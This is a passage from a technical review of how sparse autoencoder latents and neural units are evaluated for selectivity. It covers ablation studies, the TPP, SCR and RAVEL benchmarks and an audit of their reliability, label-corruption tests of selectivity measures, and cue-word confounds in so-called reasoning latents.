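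In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Selectivity rose with depth while damage fell, which alone could produce a negative correlation across a whole network. But when Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, the early layers still had a negative correlation and the later layers had none. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

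One objection to measuring overall performance is that it can hide severe damage to a single class. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that matters for only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy falls ten times as much. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured accuracy on each class separately, and found that selectivity predicted losses on individual classes reasonably well.

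*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weak correlation, only about 0.22 in absolute value, between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class when that unit is removed. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit is selective for, and gains in other classes can hide the loss.

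Ablation shows whether a trained network relies on a selective unit, but not whether the network needed to learn one. In that paper, Leavitt and Morcos therefore also added a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that networks needed little class selectivity, and that reducing it sometimes improved their performance. This is good evidence that class selectivity is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that ordinary networks ignore their selective units, since a network may find another solution when training discourages the usual one.

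Some selective SAE latents do affect the model's predictions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined latents tied to a single token in eight combinations of model and SAE. In all eight, ablating these latents lowered the model's score for their token more than ablating matched control latents did. But in SAEs for a Llama model, the token often kept roughly the same rank among the model's predictions, which suggests that the model had other sources for the same information.

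### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned ablation into a score for whole SAEs, called targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It needs a dataset that assigns each text to one of several classes, such as biographies sorted by profession. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each class on the model's activations.
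2. For each class, rank the SAE latents by their effect on that class's probe.
3. Set the top $N$ latents for the class to zero, and run all the probes on the SAE's output.
4. Subtract the other probes' average loss of accuracy from the target probe's loss.

The ranking in the second step uses

$$I = (\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{P})(\bar a_{pos}-\bar a_{neg})$$

where $\mathbf{d}_a$ is the latent's direction, $\mathbf{P}$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\bar a_{pos}$ and $\bar a_{neg}$ are the latent's mean activations on texts inside and outside the class. A latent that is equally active on both gets zero, however strongly its direction affects the probe.

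If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after removing the latents for class $i$, the score is

$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The published formulas subtract in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score. The version above fits the positive scores that researchers report. The formula in the 2024 paper also has maxima where the later SAEBench post has means.

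Suppose the classes are nurse, professor, surgeon and journalist, and removing the top latents for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75, a loss of 0.20. The other three probes lose 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, an average of 0.05. The difference for nurses is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the SAE's score is the average of this difference over all four professions.

Very different SAEs can have the same TPP score. Average accuracy losses of 0.15 on the targeted concepts and 0 on the others give a score of 0.15, but so do losses of 0.45 and 0.30, where removing the latents also substantially lowers accuracy on the other concepts. The two average losses are therefore more informative than their difference alone.

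Karvonen and colleagues argue that setting latents to zero is a stricter test than using them to steer a model, because a few latents may be enough to steer even if many others represent the same concept. If an SAE divides dogs equally among 50 breed latents, removing 20 of them still leaves 60% of dogs represented. TPP scores therefore depend on how completely a few latents capture a concept as well as on how well the SAE separates concepts.

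TPP is a causal test only in a limited sense, because the probes read the SAE's output directly and the rest of the language model never runs. The score is therefore fast to compute, but a latent can do well on TPP even if no later layer of the model uses it.

### Spurious correlation removal and RAVEL

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether ablation can remove an unwanted shortcut from a probe. In the standard example, researchers train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. They then remove the latents that most affect a separate gender probe, and test the original probe on a balanced set of men and women in both professions. The score is

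$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl}-A_{base}}{A_{oracle}-A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the removal has closed half of the gap and the score is 0.5. A score below zero means that the removal did more harm to the profession signal than good.

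In the original method, a person decided which latents were irrelevant to the task. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model instead, then found that scores with and without this filter were highly correlated (0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP), so SAEBench omits the filter.

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark first used to compare five families of interpretability methods on Llama 2 7B, tests how edits to activations change the model's answers. In the SAEBench version, researchers encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with an SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They then put the altered activations back into the model and check its answers. Ideally, the model now says that Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how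 well the other facts are preserved, and the final score is their average. One Gemma 2 2B SAE scored 0.68 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, for a final score of 0.71.

RAVEL comes closer to testing what the model uses than TPP or SCR do. But it copies values instead of removing them, so success does not show that the selected latents are the only ones that encode the fact.

### An audit of the benchmark

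David Chanin, who also led the research on feature absorption, tested how reliable these scores are in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The paper checks whether a score stays the same when it is measured again on the same SAE, whether it improves as an SAE trains, and whether it tracks the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data.

To test repeatability, Chanin scored a public SAE with about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be statistically reliable. The larger probing suite uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five.

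| Score | Mean | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger probing suite, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

With 50 latents removed, another SAE would need almost twice this one's TPP score for a single comparison to show that it was better. Percentages make the probing scores look less variable, because accuracy starts at about 0.5 instead of 0. But even as a share of the 0.30 by which the larger suite exceeds 0.5, its variation is under 1%. The 23% variation in TPP was the highest of four SAEs, but the others still varied by 18%, 7.3% and 5.7% with 50 latents removed, far more than sparse probing.

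### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. TPP rose over training on all four SAEs with 10 or fewer latents removed, but fell on all four with 50 or more removed. SCR also fell on all four with 50 or more latents removed, and on two of them with 10 removed, the standard setting.

A score that falls with training is suspect because it ranks a less trained SAE above a more trained one. A developer who relied on it would stop training early, and might reject a new design because it learns faster. The fall does not prove that the score is faulty, since training could make an SAE worse in some ways, such as by increasing absorption, and a correct measure should show that. But sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all improved during the same training runs.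 A score is also hard to interpret if it rises or falls on the same SAE depending on how many latents one removes.

Karvonen and colleagues had tested the two metrics by checking whether TPP and SCR scores improved during training, and reported that both did on average. Their results may be compatible with Chanin's, because a score could rise quickly at first and then decline. Their SAEs trained for only about 200 million tokens, and most of the gains came early, with the first tenth of training producing 85% of the final SCR score. Chanin measured the trend after the first 100 million tokens. However, Chanin saw similar declines in a second set of SAEs that trained for only 300 million tokens.

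### Scores against known features

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. One measure of true quality was how closely the latents' directions matched those of the known features. The other was how well each latent's firing predicted its best-matching feature, measured by F1. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with both measures.

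| Score | Match of directions | F1 of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin accepts a score if it tracks either measure. F1 is the more relevant of the two for judging selectivity because it combines purity and sensitivity, but none of the scores in the table tracks it well. Sparse probing tracks F1 poorly, probably because the probe fits its own threshold, so a latent is not penalized for firing weakly on many irrelevant inputs.

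TPP has no good setting, judging by the table and the training results together. With 10 latents removed, its score improves during training but is unrelated to how well the directions match, while with 500 removed, it is related to the match but falls during training. SCR with 10 latents removed looks better, but a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Across three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR and how well the directions match ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, though some of that spread is noise because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

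Sparse probing has weaknesses too. With 16 latents, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each, a different SAE scored highest on the original one-latent probing test for every seed. The larger suite gave the most reliable score in the audit, but it also distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

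### What only ablation can detect

Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR at all, but another experiment in the audit shows that dropping them would remove a way to detect wrong decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE, so that every latent fired exactly as before but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. Sparse probing barely changed (0.858 before and 0.857 after), and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. But TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, SCR from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290.

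Chanin counts this as a failure for sparse probing and automated interpretability, but measures of firing should give this result, since the firings had not changed. However, a latent with the wrong direction is useless for editing the model, and only the intervention scores could detect the problem. RAVEL is the best of them on current evidence, because its scores were also repeatable and improved with training. Its main limits are that SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B, and that Chanin could not test it on synthetic data, which has no language model to intervene on.

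The audit also weakens some earlier conclusions. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on five of eight measures, but two of those five were TPP and SCR. They also compared SAEs trained on a normal and a randomly initialised Pythia model, and the normal model's SAEs did clearly better on every score except TPP. They caution that this comparison is hard to interpret because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

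Researchers have continued to use both scores. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, repeatedly trained language models on their own output and tracked how well SAEs continued to work. On Pythia-160M, sparse probes, which use only a few latents, became clearly less accurate than in a control model trained on real text, while the difference in TPP between the two models stayed near zero or changed sign. Gupte and colleagues suggest that the scores capture different properties, which is possible, but TPP is noisy enough that the disagreement could mean very little. They sensibly treat sparse probing as their main evidence.

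### The position of the measurement

Ablating a single latent and measuring the effect on the model's output avoids the problems of probes, but the result depends on the position in the text. A latent may fire on a hundred tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that the SAE's activations then determine where the effect is tested.

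Suppose a latent responds to "New" in place names. Removing it may hardly affect the model's prediction of "York" in an article that has already mentioned New York ten times, but could change the prediction a great deal in an article that hasn't. If one SAE's version of the latent activates most strongly in the first article and another's in the second, the two will seem to differ in importance even if they play the same role.

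To measure how often this happens, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each, and did the same for Gemma 3 1B. Corresponding latents in two SAEs activated most strongly on the same token in only 13.9% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% for Gemma 3 1B. The rate was higher for public SAEs from Google, at 30% to 48% depending on the pair. Using more text lowered the rate, because it gave each latent more tokens on which it could peak.

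Noël then removed each latent, measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities, and calculated how much of the variation came from particular latents having different effects in different SAEs. With each SAE's own strongest tokens, this share was 7.6% for Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% for Gemma 3 1B. With the same tokens for all six SAEs, it fell to about zero and 2.4%. Differences between positions for the same latent made up 67.4% of the variation.

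The comparison covers only 93 latents in one model and 53 in the other, all from briefly trained SAEs, and a different way of choosing the shared tokens raised the 2.4% to 6.3%. The basic problem does not depend on those details, since the public SAEs disagree about positions too. An ablation result should therefore state which tokens it came from, and preferably cover several. Noël found no stated position in four of five published studies of this kind, including *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

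The effect of removing latents also depends on how much the removal changes the activations. Latents that fire often also tend to fire strongly, so removing them changes the activations more. In one comparison, removing a trained SAE's rarest latents had less raw effect than removing a random baseline's, but more effect per unit of change to the activations.

### Interpretability and steering

Steering amplifies a latent instead of removing it, by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text. The aim is to push the text towards the latent's concept. If a clear description meant that a latent controlled the matching behaviour, SAEs with more interpretable latents should be better for steering.

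Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering, using 90 SAEs on three language models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretability score, and steering with a language model's ratings of whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298 (Kendall's $\tau_b$, which compares every pair of SAEs). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

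The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 when about 50 latents were active per token, and was absent or slightly negative among the densest. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues considered only latents chosen for steering. They chose these by amplifying each latent and measuring how much the model's confidence in its next token changed.

These correlations are calculated from averages for whole SAEs, so they do not show how well a particular latent's description predicts its effect. Steering and ablation can also give different results for the same latent, since amplifying a redundant latent may change what the model writes even if removing it has no effect.

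## Testing a score by changing the labels or the text

One way to check a selectivity score is to corrupt the concept labels on purpose. A unit that responds to a concept should score lower when half of the concept's labels are removed, or when the label is added to many unrelated examples. If the score hardly changes, it is a poor guide to which concept the unit responds to. Another test changes the wording of the text to see whether a high-scoring unit still responds to the concept.

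### Too few labels and too many

Oikarinen and colleagues introduce the problem with an imaginary "pets" neuron. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the first three. The table compares its firings with four possible labels. They call the first column "recall" and the second "precision". Intersection over union is the number of images where the label applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

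| Label | Purity | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sensitivity gives a perfect score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, and purity gives one to "animal", which is too broad. Only intersection over union scores "pet" above every other label.

Two tests generalise this example. The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test adds false labels to random inputs until the concept's label count roughly doubles. Oikarinen and colleagues count a unit's score as having dropped if it falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passes if, in both tests, the score drops for more than 90% of real units and more than 90% of idealised units that match their concept perfectly.

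The tests imitate two common mistakes. Deleting labels makes the labelled concept narrower than what the unit responds to, as when a polysemantic neuron responds to cats and cars but is labelled only "cat". A measure that fails the missing-labels test is therefore bad at detecting polysemanticity. Adding labels makes the concept broader than what the unit responds to, as when a latent for flying birds is labelled "bird".

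### The tests on the worked example

Deleting half the labels in the worked example leaves 50 tokens labelled with the concept, and the latent fires on about 40 of them. Its other 160 firings now count as false positives. Adding 100 false labels instead gives 200 labelled tokens, and the latent fires on about 81 of them, because it rarely fires on the newly labelled ones.

| Score | Original labels | Half deleted | False labels added |
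|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| ROC AUC | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.697 |
| Difference in mean activation | 3.94 | 3.92 | 1.97 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Intersection over union | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with the labels | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Removing half the labels lowers ROC AUC by only 0.002, while F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.32. The drop in ROC AUC is just large enough to count under the 0.001 rule, but it would be about 0.0002 if the concept were ten times rarer. Purity has the opposite weakness, because adding the false labels raises it slightly. The class selectivity index, which Oikarinen and colleagues did not test, barely changes in either case.

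The ROC AUC behaves this way because the concept is rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the inputs that contain a concept, and these make up a share $b$ of all inputs. After half the labels disappear, half of the unit's firings count as false positives, so its false-positive rate rises from 0 to

$$\frac{b/2}{1-b/2} = \frac{b}{2-b}$$

and its ROC AUC falls by half that amount. The fall is 0.17 if half the inputs contain the concept, but 0.0025 if 1% do. Purity falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is.

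The ROC AUC is useful for comparing datasets because it is independent of the base rate, but this independence also makes it insensitive to missing labels. For a unit that either fires or does not, any score that varies smoothly with only sensitivity and the false-positive rate must barely change when the false-positive rate barely changes. No adjustment to the ROC AUC can therefore remove this insensitivity while keeping the score independent of the base rate. Balanced accuracy and the Mann–Whitney score have the same limitation.

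### Which measures pass

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 measures in eight settings. The units included final-layer and hidden neurons in image classifiers, output neurons in two GPT-2 models, and linear probes. The table covers the measures most relevant to SAE latents and probes, and gives the average share of real units whose score dropped.

| Measure | Name in the paper | Labels deleted | Labels added | Result |
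|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Average precision, concept predicts firing | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| Average precision, firing predicts concept | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| Purity | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
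| Sensitivity | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| ROC AUC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Difference in means | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

The paper tests two versions each of average precision and ROC AUC, depending on whether the concept predicts the unit's firing or the reverse. Both versions of ROC AUC fail. The usual version of average precision, in which the unit predicts the concept, is borderline only because it fails on idealised units when half the inputs contain the concept. Doubling the labels then makes nearly every input positive, so even a useless classifier would have an average precision close to 1. This version works well for rare concepts, which are the usual case for SAE latents.

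The choice of examples can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a random sample, but fails it if half the sample is the unit's most activating inputs. The score then depends mostly on what the unit does when it fires, much as purity does. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used such samples for automated interpretability, so the result affects some well-known SAE evaluations.

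Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose concept they already knew, mainly output neurons. They scored each unit against many concepts and used average precision to measure how highly the correct pairs ranked. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), average precision used as a score (0.84) and F1 (0.81). ROC AUC reached 0.76 and purity 0.67. Sensitivity fails the missing-labels test but reached 0.80, almost the same as F1, so passing both tests did not always bring a large practical advantage.

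### What a pass leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure. Cosine similarity illustrates why, since it is computed like correlation but without subtracting the means. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, the score for cosine similarity in the second comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores for every other measure stayed the same. Correlation is therefore safer, especially for residual-stream dimensions.

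F1 can also fail to detect missing labels, which the averages don't show. In one image classifier, removing half the labels lowered F1 for only 56.8% of units. F1 may miss the change when the firing threshold is so high that a unit fires much less often than the concept occurs. For example, if a latent fires on 5 of 100 concept tokens and nowhere else, deleting half the labels lowers its F1 only from 0.095 to about 0.091, a change that random variation could easily obscure.

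A single score, even one that passes the test, can't show why a match is poor. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.39 whether half the labels are missing or 100 false ones are present. Purity falls in the first case and sensitivity in the second, so reporting both distinguishes them. It is therefore sensible to use correlation or F1 to compare candidate concepts, and to report purity and sensitivity for the chosen one.

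None of the units in these experiments was an SAE latent. The argument about rare concepts applies to latents too, probably more strongly, since they fire less often than most neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced their random labels with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. In most cases, the measures that did well or badly with random labels did so again.

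Exposing a confound, however, requires different text, not just different labels. Suppose every reasoning text in a dataset contains the word "wait" and no other text does. A latent for "wait" would have perfect purity, sensitivity and F1 as a detector of reasoning. Its F1 would also fall in both tests, as it should, so neither would reveal the mistake.

### Inserting words associated with reasoning

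Ma and colleagues looked for this kind of mistake in the latents they had selected by Cohen's d. Their main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The reasoning texts came from worked solutions to mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and the other texts came from the Pile.

For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then used eight methods to insert a few of these into ordinary 64-token texts. One method put three tokens at the start, for example, and another scattered them through the text. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by its largest response to any method. A Cohen's d of at least 0.2 counted as a weak effect and at least 0.8 as a strong one.

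In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the selected latents responded at least weakly. Ma and colleagues also ran eight combinations with three more models and two other ways of ranking latents, which widened the range to 43–96%. With 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a d of even 0.2.

Counting only strong effects lowers the range to 23% to 66% in the main experiments and 1% to 8% for the two Gemma 2 models. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted words raised the latents' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the mean of 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very active latents probably account for much of the change in the mean.

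In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents on the mathematics solutions were also among the top 100 on the general answers. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly on both kinds of reasoning text, so the small overlap also suggests that many of the selected latents depend on the subject or style of a dataset.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some latents did not respond to inserted words, which could mean that they detect something deeper. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in all for the main experiments. For each latent, they had Gemini 3 Pro do the following:

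1. Propose what the latent detects, based on its top tokens and the texts that activated it most.
2. Write text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern. A counterexample succeeded if it activated the latent more than half as strongly as its best reasoning text had.
3. Paraphrase the reasoning texts that activated the latent most, keeping the meaning. A paraphrase succeeded if the activation was below 5% of the original maximum.
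4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, stopping after three successes of each kind, and then decide whether the latent tracks reasoning.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents, and none of those it examined in the further experiments, as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to a style of writing. One was active on solutions that handled the parts of a problem one at a time, but also on instructions for ironing the collars of a shirt separately. Another responded to phrases such as "I first comprehensively", including in a sentence about filtering a water supply.

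Gemini's verdicts are less convincing than its counterexamples. A search for failures shows that they exist but doesn't measure how common they are, so a latent with 95% purity on ordinary text could still fail the test. Running the same search on latents for simple concepts, such as Arabic script, would show how many good latents could pass.

Some paraphrases also seem to have removed the reasoning along with the original wording. One original text included a two-step multiplication of 63 by 400. Its apparent paraphrase includes only the general point that powers of ten and other shortcuts make large multiplications easier. A latent that tracked the calculation should not fire on this version.

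Another objection is that the definition of a reasoning feature is very strict. Ma and colleagues require a latent to respond reliably to reasoning, ignore words that merely accompany it, and stay stable when the style changes. They acknowledge that this excludes a latent that responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, and that a model could spread reasoning over many latents. Their results are good evidence that a large difference in activation does not justify calling a latent a reasoning feature, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning.

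### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the word "wait" instead of the reasoning around it. They write the activation vector for a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that all the texts share. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It has random components along $k-1$ other directions, and its expected squared length is 1.

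Suppose an SAE has a latent for each of these $k$ directions, so that without a sparsity penalty it could represent $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The code therefore keeps most of a single large component but can lose many small ones.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.5, so that components below 0.25 disappear. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. If the reasoning varies along four directions, its typical component is 0.5, and the code keeps about 42% of its squared length. If it varies along 100 directions, the typical component is only 0.1, and the code keeps about 0.2%. Ma and colleagues prove the general bound

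$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2\big] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ is the part of the code that represents $\mathbf{g}$. They prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. The effect differs from absorption, which requires one feature to be a special case of another.

This shows how an SAE could lose most of a complex behaviour even with the right dictionary, but the conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that reasoning texts have no direction in common apart from the cue. If they shared a second direction, the SAE could keep it as easily as the cue. The theorem cannot settle whether language models have such a direction, which is the question at issue. Ma and colleagues reasonably describe the analysis as motivation for their experiments.

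### New text like a latent's own examples

Tian and colleagues measure how often a latent misses ordinary cases, which a search for counterexamples does not. They count how many newly generated texts make the latent fire. Their method needs no label or description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated the latent, including ten that were among those activating it most strongly, and asked for new passages with the traits these had in common and the same amount of variety.

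If a latent does not fire on text written from a description, the problem could be with either the latent or the description. Leaving out the description avoids this ambiguity. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new text less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

The method still depends on the new text being a fair test. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 generated passages that failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples, without telling them which passages were generated. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages indistinguishable from the examples, and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of the real examples mixed in as a control indistinguishable. The generated passages also rarely copied long phrases. The check covered only latents that are easy to interpret,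 and for those, the results suggest that the failures mostly reflect the latents rather than the generated text.

Sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. The table gives results for public SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Latents in the SAE | Average sensitivity | Latents excluded beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.92–0.94 | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.85–0.87 | 79% |

Average sensitivity was high in both cases, but latents in the wider SAEs missed about twice as many passages. The decline also appeared in seven other groups of SAEs with different designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were intended to avoid the problems of scaling. It persisted when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents fired.

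Because of the exclusions, the averages describe fairly common latents that respond to local patterns. The generated passages are short, so latents must first be tested on shortened examples, but this test removes latents that depend on a longer context. Changing the test's cutoff did not alter the trend.

Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with automated interpretability scores. Some of the disagreement came from errors in those scores, since several latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores looked perfectly interpretable on inspection. There are errors in the sensitivity measure too. Of eight interpretable latents that fired on none of their new passages, three may have failed because the relevant words came at the start of the passages, with no context before them.

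A high score does not show that a latent detects every instance of a concept. The latent for words starting with S, which does not fire on "short", would probably score high, because its examples would not include "short" and the prompt instructs the language model not to introduce new kinds of variation. The method measures how reliably a latent fires on text similar to what already activates it, so its sensitivity to the whole concept could be much lower.

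### Rewording and the limit on active latents

In a TopK SAE, a latent can stop firing when the wording changes even if its value stays the same. Suppose its value is 2.0 on both a sentence and a paraphrase. If the $k$th largest value is 1.9 for the original and 2.1 for the paraphrase, the latent fires only on the original.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that such failures are systematic. They occur mostly in rare latents, and the distance between a latent's value and the cutoff helps predict them. The paper proposes pairwise rank stabilization to counter the changes in rank that paraphrasing causes.

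Allowing more latents to be active lowers the cutoff, which should raise sensitivity. Tian and colleagues did find higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents. But a larger $k$ lowered class purity in the SAEs that Jacquier and colleagues trained, so the gain in sensitivity may come with considerably lower purity.

Using a whole set of latents instead of one does not clearly solve the problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and recorded which latents were active. Changes in the set of active latents did not match how much people thought the concept had changed. Overlap between sets also matched human judgements of similarity less well than cosine similarity did. These results come from text, but they are a reason for caution about the Tversky score, which relies on the same kind of overlap.
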